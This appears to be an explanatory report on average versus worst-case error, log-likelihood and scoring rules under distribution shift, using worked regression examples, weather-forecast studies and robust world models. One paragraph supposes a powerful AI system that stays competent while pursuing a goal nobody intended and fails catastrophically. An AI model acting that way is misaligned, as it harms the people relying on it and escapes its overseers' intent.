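# Worst-case and average error in out-of-distribution evaluation, and the tail of the log-likelihood

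## What are average error, worst-case error and log-likelihood?

Out-of-distribution evaluation means testing a predictive model on data unlike the data it learned from, such as patients from another hospital or photographs from a new camera. Researchers usually summarise the results with an average, which can look good even when the model fails badly under some conditions. Two other summaries are relevant to such failures. Worst-case error is the largest error across the conditions, and log-likelihood measures how much probability the model assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

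### Point predictions and predictive distributions

A regression model takes an input x, such as today's weather readings, and predicts a number y, such as tomorrow's temperature. Some models return a point prediction, which is a single value such as 20 degrees. Others return a predictive distribution, which gives each possible value of y a probability or, if y is continuous, a probability density. The area under the density curve over any interval is the probability that y falls in that interval. For tomorrow's temperature, the density might be a bell curve centred on 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree.

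Reducing a distribution to its mean gives a point prediction but discards information that can't be recovered from the mean alone. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, give a toy dataset in which y clusters around more than one value for the same x. The mean falls between the clusters, so even a perfect prediction of it can be far from any value that y takes. They object that the common benchmarks for tabular models mainly score the mean, although several of these models now output whole distributions.

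### Mean squared error

For N test points with observed values yᵢ and predictions μᵢ, the mean squared error is

MSE = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − μᵢ)²

Suppose a model predicts 20, 22 and 25 degrees on three days and the measured temperatures are 21, 22 and 23. The errors are 1, 0 and −2, their squares are 1, 0 and 4, and the mean of the squares (MSE) is 5/3, or about 1.67 squared degrees. Many papers instead report the square root of the MSE (RMSE, here 1.29 degrees), which is in the original unit and gives the same ranking of models. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of y given x.

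Squaring errors is a choice about how much large errors should count. Landsgesell and colleagues compare five artificial models on the interval from −3 to 3. One is off by 0.1 everywhere, while another is exactly right except in a strip of width 0.4, where it is off by 2. The first has the best MSE (0.01), and the second ranks fourth (about 0.27). When they raise errors to the power 0.2 instead of squaring them, the model with the bad strip ranks first. Higher powers give the largest errors more of the weight, and in the limit only the largest error matters, so MSE already gives some extra weight to the worst case.

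### Log-likelihood and the Gaussian formula

The log-likelihood of an outcome is the logarithm of the probability, or density, that the model gave it. If it rains, a model that gave rain a probability of 0.5 scores log 0.5 = −0.69. At a probability of 0.1 it would score −2.30, and at zero it would score minus infinity. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Higher log-likelihoods are better. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) reverses the sign, so lower is better, as with MSE. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) defines the test log-likelihood as the average of these logarithms over the held-out points.

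For a continuous y the most common predictive distribution is the Gaussian, the bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its density at y is

p(y) = (1/√(2πσ²)) · exp(−(y−μ)²/(2σ²))

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives

NLL = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y−μ)²/(2σ²)

The first term increases with σ, because a wider curve spreads its probability more thinly, and it is the same whatever the outcome. The second term penalises error and depends on it only through the standardised residual (y−μ)/σ, which is the error measured in predicted standard deviations. With μ = 20 and σ = 1, the negative log-likelihood is 0.92 + 0.50 = 1.42 nats for an outcome of 21 and 0.92 + 4.50 = 5.42 nats for an outcome of 23. Because the second term grows with the square of the residual, a model whose σ is far too small for new conditions can produce very large values on a few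 points, and this causes the heavy tail under distribution shift.

### Where the two measures agree and where they part

Hold σ at one constant value for every point and every model, and average the formula over the test set:

average NLL = ½ log(2πσ²) + MSE/(2σ²)

Everything except the MSE is now a constant, and the constant multiplying it is positive. The NLL is therefore an increasing affine function of the MSE (a straight line with positive slope), so minimising one minimises the other (McCulloch and Kuhl, *Discovering uncertainty*, 2025). Jewson's *Use of the likelihood for measuring the skill of probabilistic forecasts* (2003) gives the same result for comparisons between forecasts. When two Gaussian forecasts have the same constant spread, the one with the higher likelihood always has the lower MSE. This link between likelihood and MSE is specific to the Gaussian. *Halo* (2026), a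 paper on improving forecasts by estimating their variance, also gives the corresponding formula for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. That formula uses the absolute error instead of the squared error.

The agreement no longer holds when each model predicts its own σ. For example, suppose every error has size 1 for Model A and size 2 for Model B.

| | MSE | Average NLL if both use σ = 1 | σ the model itself predicts | Average NLL with that σ |
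|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 7.53 |
| Model B | 4 | 2.92 | 2 | 2.11 |

Model A is the better point predictor and has the lower NLL when both models share a σ. With its own σ, its NLL is more than five nats per point higher than the other model's, because its errors are four times the standard deviation it predicted. If Model A had predicted σ = 1, its NLL would have been 1.42, which is again the lower of the two. The ranking reverses only because Model A's σ is too small, and MSE doesn't measure this because it doesn't include σ.

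A model that overestimates the noise can also have a lower log-likelihood than a model with a larger average error. Deshpande and colleagues fitted two Gaussian processes (a flexible method of curve fitting) to a noisy sine wave whose noise had variance 0.1. They fixed the noise variance of one model at 1.6. That model still recovered the wave, with an RMSE of 0.355. The other model missed the wave entirely, with an RMSE of 0.737, but had a substantially higher test log-likelihood.

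RMSE and log-likelihood can disagree even when every parameter is fitted properly. The paper's second example fits two straight-line models by maximum likelihood to 100,000 points. The first model has the right line but the wrong shape of noise, while the second has the right shape of noise but a line displaced by a constant. On 395,000 test points, the first had the lower RMSE (1.000 against 1.025) and the second had the higher log-likelihood (−1.389 against −1.420), with standard errors far too small to explain either gap. The displaced line raised the second model's RMSE, and the wrong shape of noise lowered the first model's log-likelihood.

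NLL and MSE also affect training differently. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) points out that when a model predicts the variance, the gradient of the NLL with respect to the mean scales each error by 1/σ² ("heteroscedastic" means that the variance changes with the input). Points that the model already fits well get a small σ and therefore more weight, while points with large errors get less. MSE instead gives large errors the most influence. A model trained on NLL may therefore still fit its hardest region poorly when it is tested.

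### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a predictive distribution and an outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. The logarithmic score, −log p(y), is strictly proper. Conventions differ on whether higher or lower scores are better, but this doesn't affect whether a rule is proper.

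Suppose rain has a true probability of 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 has an expected log-likelihood of −0.61, and one who exaggerates to 0.9 has −0.76. If the score is instead the plain probability given to the outcome, the honest report scores 0.58 on average and a report of complete certainty scores 0.70, so this score rewards forecasters for claiming more confidence than they have. Squared error is proper, because its expected value is best at the true mean. It is not strictly proper, because a forecast with the right mean scores as well as the true distribution, however wrong its spread.

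Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution scores best in expectation. It does not determine how two imperfect models rank, and in practice all models are imperfect. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) compares two forecasts of outcomes drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, one too wide by some factor and the other too narrow by the same factor. The wide forecast gets the better log score, while the narrow one gets the better continuous ranked probability score, which is also strictly proper. For a factor of two, the Gaussian formula gives expected NLLs of 1.74 for the wide forecast and 2.23 for the narrow one, so the log score penalizes overconfidence more than the same degree of vagueness.

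### Why a log density needs a baseline

A probability has no unit, but a density is a probability per unit of y, so its value changes with that unit. Suppose a forecast of a person's height has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres and the outcome equals the mean. The NLL is 2.53 if height is measured in centimetres and −2.08 if it is measured in metres. The difference of log 100, or 4.61 nats, comes only from the change of unit. The NLL can be negative because a density can exceed one, as *Neuronal Stochastic Attention Circuit (NSAC) for Probabilistic Representation Learning* (2026) notes in defining its metrics, and the logarithm of such a density is positive.

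An NLL of 2.5 on its own therefore means very little. Models can still be compared, because a change of unit adds the same constant to every model's score, which cancels in the difference. Du proves this for any smooth one-to-one transformation of y, for example from wind speed to its cube, which governs wind power. If one model's NLL is 0.69 nats (log 2) lower than another's, it assigned the outcomes twice the density, in the geometric average. A sensible baseline is a simple forecast that ignores x, such as the historical distribution of y. Absolute values are also hard to compare between different metrics of predictive uncertainty. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression Models*, found this for 13 such metrics and compared the rankings the metrics produced instead.

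### Environments and distribution shift

The usual argument for test log-likelihood assumes that training and test points come independently from the same distribution. Out-of-distribution evaluation drops that assumption. An environment e is one condition, site, period or intervention under which test data arise, and each environment has its own joint distribution of x and y. Distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions, and test data from a shifted distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. Testing it on new United Nations documents is an in-distribution test, while testing it on requests from ordinary users, which have shorter sentences and more colloquial wording, is an OOD test.

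Write R(e) for the model's expected loss in environment e. With squared error as the loss, R(e) is that environment's MSE. One of Arjovsky's examples makes it easy to compute. An input X₁ is Gaussian with variance 1; the outcome is Y = X₁ plus noise; a second input is X₂ = βY plus noise, and both noises have variance 1. Only β changes between environments, and training covers β = 10 and β = 20. Compare a predictor that returns X₁ with one that returns X₂/10, the second chosen for simple arithmetic. For K environments, the two summaries are:

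| Predictor | R(e) at β = 10 | R(e) at β = 20 | Average: (1/K) Σ R(e) | Worst case: max over e of R(e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₂/10 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 2.01 |

The two predictors have almost equal average errors, but their maximum errors differ by a factor of two. If we add an environment with β = −200, a test case Arjovsky suggests, the MSE of X₂/10 there is about 882, while the MSE of X₁ stays at 1. Worst-case error is the largest error over a particular set of environments, so it is undefined until the evaluator specifies the set.

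The average error also depends on how the environments are weighted. Averaging over environments weights each one equally, whereas pooling all the test points gives more weight to environments with more data. If 900 points come from a site with an MSE of 1 and 100 from a site with an MSE of 11, the pooled MSE is 2 and the average over sites is 6. Arjovsky also considers weighting environments by how likely they are to occur. This would be the natural average for someone who knew those probabilities, but he doubts that people can often write them down.

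### The unit of the worst case

"Worst" can refer to a single test point, to a group (points that share some attribute, such as patients over 65, wherever they were treated) or to an environment. The choice changes the answer even on a tiny dataset. Here are the squared errors for eight patients in two hospitals, with the hospitals as the environments:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Hospital MSE |
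|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 9 | 3 |
| Hospital 2 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4 |
| Age-group MSE | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 overall |

The worst single error is 9, the worst group has an MSE of 4.5, and the worst environment has an MSE of 4. The patient with the largest error is not in the hospital with the largest MSE. The choice of unit depends on what the evaluation is for. From here on, "worst-case MSE" means the largest environment-level MSE, found by averaging the squared errors within each environment and then taking the maximum, unless the text names another unit.

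The same distinction applies to log-likelihood, except that the worst case is the minimum because higher is better. The minimum over single points is the log-likelihood of the outcome to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The minimum over environment averages is the average log-likelihood in the environment whose outcomes the model predicted worst on average. The two can differ by hundreds of nats on the same test, so this report states whether each minimum below is over points or environment averages.

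## What does an average error hide under distribution shift?

An average can rank a model first even though it fails badly in one environment. A small example with two models makes the arithmetic visible. Let N(0, 1) stand for a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

X ~ N(0, 1)

Y = X + ε, where the noise ε has variance 1

Z = Y + η, where the noise η has variance 0.25

Both noise terms are Gaussian with mean 0 and independent of everything else. X could be a forecast of a river's level (measured from its usual height), Z the reading of an automatic gauge, and Y the true level, which a surveyor confirms later. The models predict Y.

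### One bad environment in twenty

Model A ignores the gauge and predicts X. Its error is the noise ε, so its MSE is 1. Model B uses both inputs and predicts (X + 4Z)/5, which is the mean of Y given X and Z. The gauge gets four times the weight because its noise has a quarter of the variance. Substituting X = Y − ε and Z = Y + η gives B's error:

(X + 4Z)/5 − Y = (4η − ε)/5

This error has variance (16 × 0.25 + 1)/25 = 0.2, so B's MSE on data like the training data is a fifth of A's.

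Now suppose that at some test sites the gauge reads too high by a constant δ, so that Z = Y + η + δ. B's predictions move up by 0.8δ, and

MSE of B = 0.2 + (0.8δ)² = 0.2 + 0.64δ²

A doesn't use Z, so its MSE stays at 1. At δ = 4, B's MSE is 10.44. (B's log-likelihood also collapses there if B goes on reporting its training-time standard deviation.)

If 19 of 20 environments have no shift and one has δ = 4, B's average MSE is (19 × 0.2 + 10.44)/20 = 0.712, and A's is 1. An evaluator who compares averages therefore picks B, even though B's worst-case MSE is more than ten times A's.

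If a share p of the environments has this shift, B's average is 0.2 + 10.24p, which reaches 1 at p = 7.8%. One shifted environment among 13 leaves B ahead, and one among 12 puts A ahead. For any δ, the two averages are equal at p = 1.25/δ²:

| Shift δ | MSE of A | MSE of B | Share of shifted environments at which the averages are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | no such share |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | no such share (B is ahead even if all are shifted) |
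| 2 | 1 | 2.76 | 31.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 10.44 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 64.20 | 1.25% |

Choosing B can be reasonable for someone who runs all 20 sites and whose loss is the sum of the squared errors, because B makes that sum smaller. But B doesn't reduce the loss for someone who lives by the river with the faulty gauge, and the figure 0.712 doesn't show this.

The same reasoning holds for any average, because an average is a weighted sum Σ wₑR(e) whose weights reflect how often the evaluator sampled each condition, so a failure contributes its size multiplied by its share. If the faulty gauges make up a share p of the test, B's MSE at those sites can rise to 0.2 + 0.8/p before the averages are equal. At p = 0.001, that is an MSE of about 800.

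### Why a trained model relies on an unstable input

B relies on Z because Z was the better guide to Y in training. Consider all predictors that put weight w on Z and 1 − w on X. Their MSE is

(1 − w)² + 0.25w² + w²δ²

The training data all have δ = 0, so the last term vanishes and the minimum is at w = 0.8, which is Model B. More training data of the same kind would only confirm that choice. The cost of the shift appears in the last term, and nothing in the training error penalises it. Here are four of these predictors on the same 20 environments:

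| Weight w on Z | MSE at δ = 0 | MSE at δ = 4 | Average over the 20 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Model A) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.06 (lowest worst case) | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0.49 (lowest average) | 0.32 | 4.13 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 (Model B) | 0.20 | 10.44 | 0.71 |

Even the predictor with the lowest average error on these environments has a worst-case error about four times A's. Including the shifted environment in the average reduces the predictor's reliance on Z but doesn't remove it, because Z is still useful in the other 19.

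This pattern requires an input whose relation to the outcome is strong in training but changes elsewhere. Researchers call such a relation a spurious correlation, and the usual example is the background of a photograph. In the gauge example, using Z is right on the training distribution because X alone can't do as well. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed that models also rely on such features in easy tasks where one would expect them to succeed without doing so. For linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, the researchers traced this behaviour to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that spurious correlations create in the training data.

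### Average and worst-group accuracy

Most of the evidence on spurious correlations comes from classification, where researchers report accuracy instead of MSE and define groups by combining a label with an attribute. *ProME* (2026) lists the usual datasets. Waterbirds pairs the type of bird with the background, CelebA pairs blond hair with gender, and CivilComments covers toxic comments about different identity groups. A classifier that relies on the background can classify most of the bird photographs correctly and still misclassify most of the few that show a bird against an unusual background.

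Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues introduced group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which instead minimises the loss of the worst group. If the training data included both kinds of environment, group DRO would give w = 0.06 in the table above. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) credits the same researchers for its practice of reporting average and worst-group accuracy side by side. WILDS, a collection of datasets that Koh and colleagues published in 2021, made real shifts, such as a change of hospital, a standard part of such tests.

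Training for the worst group doesn't guarantee lower error on shifted data. *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) compared ten training methods on regression tasks, including predicting the power used by cargo ships. On the real ship data, ERM had a mean absolute error of 996 kW in distribution and 1,576 kW out of distribution. Group DRO, which minimizes loss on the worst training group, had almost the same error in distribution (993 kW) but a higher error out of distribution (1,784 kW), although the results varied considerably between runs.

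As with environments, an average over groups can weight them by size or equally, and recent papers do both. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights groups by their size in the training data and acknowledges that this makes disparities between groups less visible. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) weights its four groups equally and also reports the result for the worst group.

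Weighting groups equally can greatly reduce how much an average hides. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of groups, tested them on a balanced mixture, and found that the balanced average rose together with worst-group accuracy. In the gauge example, giving the shifted and unshifted conditions equal weight raises B's average to 5.32, well above A's. But the evaluator must know the groups beforehand and have enough data from each, and a balanced average still lets good performance on one group offset bad performance on another.

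*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) gives a table in which the ranking changes with the size of the shift. It compares ways of combining several models, at shift levels from 0 (none) to 1 (full):

| Method | Accuracy at shift 0 | at 0.32 | at 0.66 | at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 78.5% | 74.9% | 71.4% | 67.1% |
| Robust satisficing ensemble | 77.6% | 75.9% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

ERM is 0.9 points ahead without a shift and 4.9 points behind under the full shift. On a test set that mixes only these two conditions, ERM has the higher average as long as fully shifted cases make up less than 0.9/(0.9 + 4.9), or about 15.5%, of the total. The same calculation gave 7.8% for the gauges. The fragile method keeps the higher average up to a larger share of shifted cases here because the gap under full shift is about five times the gap without one, compared with about twelve times for the gauges.

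### When the hidden part is the majority

An average can hide even common failures. Across many benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, and researchers have often taken this as a sign that spurious correlations matter little in practice. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for subsets of the test data on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. Their method, OODSelect, takes a table of which models classified which examples correctly and searches for the subset of a given size on which the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is lowest.

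On chest X-rays from a hospital system not included in training, the correlation across models was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, or 77% of the total. For wildlife photographs from a new camera location, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the set. The more accurate chest X-ray models did worse on patients with pleural conditions (those affecting the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, which contains the heart).

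The overall correlation can be positive even when the correlation on three quarters of the data is negative, because each subset affects the average by its share of the data multiplied by the size of the difference between models on it. If one model is 2 points worse than another on 77% of the images and 20 points better on the remaining 23%, it is about 3 points better overall.

Searching for subsets with a negative correlation may turn them up by selection alone. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore searched with some models and tested the subsets on others, so the pattern isn't peculiar to the models used in the search. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had only weak correlations, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the finding. However, the test used the same examples as the search, and an optimised subset doesn't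 necessarily correspond to a condition that a hospital would meet. The effect also varies a lot. In PACS, a set of pictures in different artistic styles, the largest subset with a negative correlation had 250 images, or 6%. The abstract published at NeurIPS states that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of aggregation, which fits this variation better than the "is often" of an earlier version.

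### Weather records

Weather forecasting provides a comparison on a continuous outcome with very large samples. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, against HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A preprint appeared in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The study counts a value as a record if it is beyond the most extreme value for the same grid cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside the Antarctic region.

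On overall RMSE, GraphCast and Fuxi beat HRES for temperature at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made), and all three AI models beat it for wind at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat every AI model at almost all lead times, by the widest margin in short-range forecasts. The AI models underestimated the heat in hot records and the cold in cold ones, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. B's bias of 0.8δ grows in the same way, but it comes from an input that has become misleading, whereas Zhang and colleagues attribute the weather errors to a failure to extrapolate beyond the training data.

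The overall RMSE was so insensitive to this because heat records are rare. The test covers 244,450 land cells twice a day, or about 179 million cases in 2020, and about one in 1,100 of them is a heat record. In the gauge example, B's MSE in a condition that rare could be about 880 before its average reached A's.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, dispute what the reversal means. Models trained on squared error predict the mean of the possible temperatures, whereas HRES simulates a single course of the weather, which can come out hotter or cooler than that mean. Scoring only record-breaking cases therefore favours HRES, because it produces more extreme values.

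Model A shows this effect even without a shift. It predicts X, which is the best possible prediction of Y from X alone. But in the cases where Y turned out to be 4, X has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5, so A's MSE is 2² + 0.5 = 4.5. A model that exaggerates by predicting 2X has an MSE of 2 on the same cases, even though its MSE over all cases is twice A's. Forecasters call this the forecaster's dilemma.

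Zhang and colleagues anticipated the problem and repeated the comparison on cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES again had the lower error. This weakens the objection, but the set of events was much smaller.

Wessel and colleagues instead compared models that forecast whole distributions. They tested two probabilistic AI systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, against an ensemble of 50 runs of the European Centre's physics-based model, on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score to evaluate forecasts, made three days ahead, of whether a heat record would occur. This score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1. WeatherNext2 improved on the ensemble's score by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every run in the physics-based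 ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2.

Those results depend partly on which data are treated as the truth. HRES's own starting analysis contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 occur in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the same forecasts against ERA5, the advantage of the AI models shrank, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC. The AI models again scored better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Errors in the reference data affect scores on a subset of extremes much more than they affect an overall average, because a small difference decides whether a case belongs to the subset.

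So there is good evidence that the rankings on overall RMSE did not carry over to the records. It is less clear whether the reversal reveals a defect in the AI models. Wessel and colleagues studied different AI models, in one year and for heat only, and they say their results don't rule out problems with extrapolation.

A controlled experiment supports the extrapolation explanation more directly. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one AI model, FourCastNet, on different selections of the same historical data. They trained one version on all the data. For another, they removed every sample with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, which excludes roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. For a control version, they removed the same number of samples at random from those without such storms.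 They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class.

All versions had similar RMSE on global weather. On the Category 5 storms, the full and control versions forecast the intensification fairly well, while the version trained without strong storms predicted only moderate ones, with pressures barely below 980 hPa (Category 5 begins at about 970). All versions minimise the same kind of loss, so the objection about comparing means with single simulations doesn't apply, and the control rules out the smaller training set as the cause. The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme.

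Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model without strong storms from one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific. These versions did much better in that basin than the version trained without strong tropical storms from anywhere. An unfamiliar location therefore reduced accuracy less than an unfamiliar intensity, and splitting the test data by region alone would have missed the more serious failure.

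An average can also understate how well a model performs in difficult conditions. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three recent probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. Both operational models improved on the European Centre's ensemble by a larger percentage near the cyclones than over the whole globe, as measured by the continuous ranked probability score.

### When the error rises and the normalised error falls

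Averages can also mislead when researchers divide the MSE by the variance of the observed test values, which gives the normalised mean squared error (NMSE). Always predicting the test-set mean gives an NMSE of 1, and lower values are better. The division makes errors comparable between variables with different units, but under distribution shift the variance can change as well as the error.

Thumm and Chen (2026), in *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models*, provide a clear case. They generated artificial systems of variables that influence one another over time, and trained a small neural network to predict what happens after an intervention, such as fixing one variable at a chosen value. They tested it on 1,000 new systems of the same kind and on 1,000 systems that were larger and more densely connected, with more complex nonlinear relations. The results were:

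| | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 216.87 | 265.97 |
| Mean absolute error | 81.68 | 163.25 |
| Correct direction of the effect | 70.4% | 62.7% |
| Correlation with the true size of the effect | 0.821 | 0.599 |
| NMSE | 0.99 | 0.72 |

Every measure except NMSE got worse. Thumm and Chen explain that the outcomes in the out-of-distribution set have a higher variance, which can be checked from their figures. Squaring the RMSE gives an MSE of about 47,000 in distribution and 70,700 out of distribution. Dividing each by its NMSE gives the variance of the outcomes, about 47,500 and 98,300. The MSE grew by 50% while the variance roughly doubled, so the NMSE, which is the MSE divided by the variance, fell. R², the share of variance that a model explains, is 1 minus the NMSE here and would have risen from 0.01 to 0.28.

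The paper describes its network as a proof of concept. Elsewhere it lists an RMSE of 176.45 for what appears to be the same network, without explaining the difference. That makes the absolute errors uncertain, but the explanation of the reversal is arithmetic and doesn't depend on them. Model A can produce the same reversal. In training, its MSE is 1 and the variance of Y is 2, so its NMSE is 0.5. In an environment where X has a variance of 9 and the noise ε has a variance of 2, A's MSE doubles to 2, but the variance of Y rises to 11, so the NMSE falls to 0.18.

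An NMSE computed this way measures how much better the model is than a constant prediction equal to the test set's own mean, but not whether errors have grown. Measuring error growth requires the same denominator in every environment, and the variance of the in-distribution outcomes is a natural choice. With that denominator, the NMSE in Thumm and Chen's experiment would have risen from 0.99 to 1.49.

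## Over what should the worst case be taken, and when is it too strict?

An evaluator who distrusts averages can instead report the largest error over points, groups or environments. Each option reveals a different kind of failure and is affected differently by bad data.

### Points, groups and environments

Taking the worst case over individual inputs exposes an isolated error that an average would dilute, and gives the evaluator a specific input to inspect. But this worst-point error is usually a hopeless training target. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution* that no method can in general minimise it without having every possible input and its correct output. It also ranks classifiers poorly. If each mistake has a loss of 1, every classifier that makes any mistake has a worst-point loss of 1.

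Taking the worst case over groups reveals a failure on one kind of example wherever it occurs, but only if someone recorded the attribute that defines the group. To take it over environments, the evaluator needs to know only where the data came from. This reveals a failure confined to particular conditions, such as the faulty gauge, but can miss one that affects a small minority of examples in each environment.

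Suppose a model's MSE is 1 everywhere, until a clerk mistypes one observed value and the error there becomes 20, which makes the worst-point squared error 400. The mistake raises the MSE to about 9 in an environment of 50 points, but only to 1.4 in one of 1,000. Averaging over a small environment therefore gives little protection against such mistakes. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) uses a collection of molecules, OGB-MolPCBA, whose 43,793 test environments contain 3.6 molecules on average, so a maximum over those environments is nearly a maximum over points.

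More data doesn't help against noise that affects all the labels. If the recorded outcomes contain random errors with mean 0 and variance s², independent of the model's errors, the expected MSE of every model rises by s². In classification, if a tenth of a group's labels are wrong, a classifier that is always right scores 90% on that group. So the group or environment with the worst score may just be the one with the noisiest labels.

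### Reasons to use the maximum

The largest error R(e) among the environments considered is an upper bound on the error Σ wₑR(e) for any mixture of them, so we don't need to predict the future weights wₑ. Arjovsky adds that even if we knew the probabilities of all possible environments, the average error over them would often be too hard to compute.

Averages are also a poor guide when a single failure can do irreversible damage, because later successes can't undo it. People who work on the safety of powerful AI systems particularly worry about this case. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses. Its average performance is almost perfect, but over ten million independent uses the probability of at least one catastrophe is above 99.99%. Testers are unlikely to find all such failures beforehand, since deployment exposes the system to far more situations than any test.

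The worst-case requirement in this argument applies mainly to a system that remains competent while pursuing a goal nobody intended. The argument doesn't require good predictions everywhere. A system that behaves erratically in an unfamiliar situation can also do harm, but eliminating every such failure is probably impossible. Worst-case MSE falls far short of what the argument requires, because it averages the error within each environment and covers only the environments in the test. It can therefore be low even if the system could, in rare cases, cause a catastrophe.

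A result from reinforcement learning gives a more specific reason for attending to the maximum. In reinforcement learning an agent learns from rewards, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts how the environment will respond to each action, so that policies can train inside it. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, derived a limit on how badly such a policy can do in the real environment. They measure this by its regret, which is the expected total reward of the best policy for that environment minus the policy's own. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts only γ times as much, then

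largest regret ≤ [4γ/(1 − γ)²] × largest expected error of the world model

Both maxima are taken over the environments, and the regret is also maximized over all reward functions. The error is the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Its expectation is over the states and actions reached by an exploration policy that seeks out large errors. A low average over environments doesn't give the same protection, because regret may still be large in one badly modelled environment.

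The derivation assumes that the policy that is best inside the world model can be found for any reward function and environment, though Rigter and colleagues concede that in practice nobody finds the exact best policy. It also assumes that the model's internal summary of past observations keeps everything relevant to future rewards, so that all the error lies in the predicted transitions. The derivation gives only an upper bound on regret, although their introduction describes minimising the maximum error as equivalent to minimising the maximum regret. The bound is also loose. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier on the expected error is 39,600, while regret can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless the expected error is below about 0.0025.

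Their algorithm, WAKER, collects more training data in environments where an ensemble of models disagrees most, using that disagreement to estimate the error. They compared it with random sampling of environments on simulated robots that walk over rough terrain or push blocks. Since regret depends on an unknown best policy, they reported the mean score of the worst 10 of 100 runs. The better version of WAKER scored 0.71 on a block-sorting task, against 0.40 for random sampling, and 818 against 749 on walking. It did better on almost all the tasks, and its world model had lower image-prediction error on the worst tenth of trajectories. These results fit the bound, although the experiments didn't measure the quantities in it. Training only in the most complex environment scored 0.24 on the sorting task, well below random sampling, so focusing on the hardest environment doesn't reliably improve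 worst-case performance.

### Noisy environments and excess error

The total variation distance is zero whenever the predicted distribution is right, however random the environment. MSE doesn't have this property. Write f(x) for the model's prediction and mₑ(x) for the true mean of Y given x in environment e. Then

R(e) = noise variance in e + E[(f(x) − mₑ(x))²]

No model can have an MSE below the noise variance there. The remaining term is the excess error, the part that a better model could remove. Arjovsky raises the objection that some environments are more random than others and will dominate the maximum. Two invented models, C and D, show the effect:

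| | Noise variance | MSE of C | MSE of D | Excess error of C | Excess error of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet environment | 1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Noisy environment | 9 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
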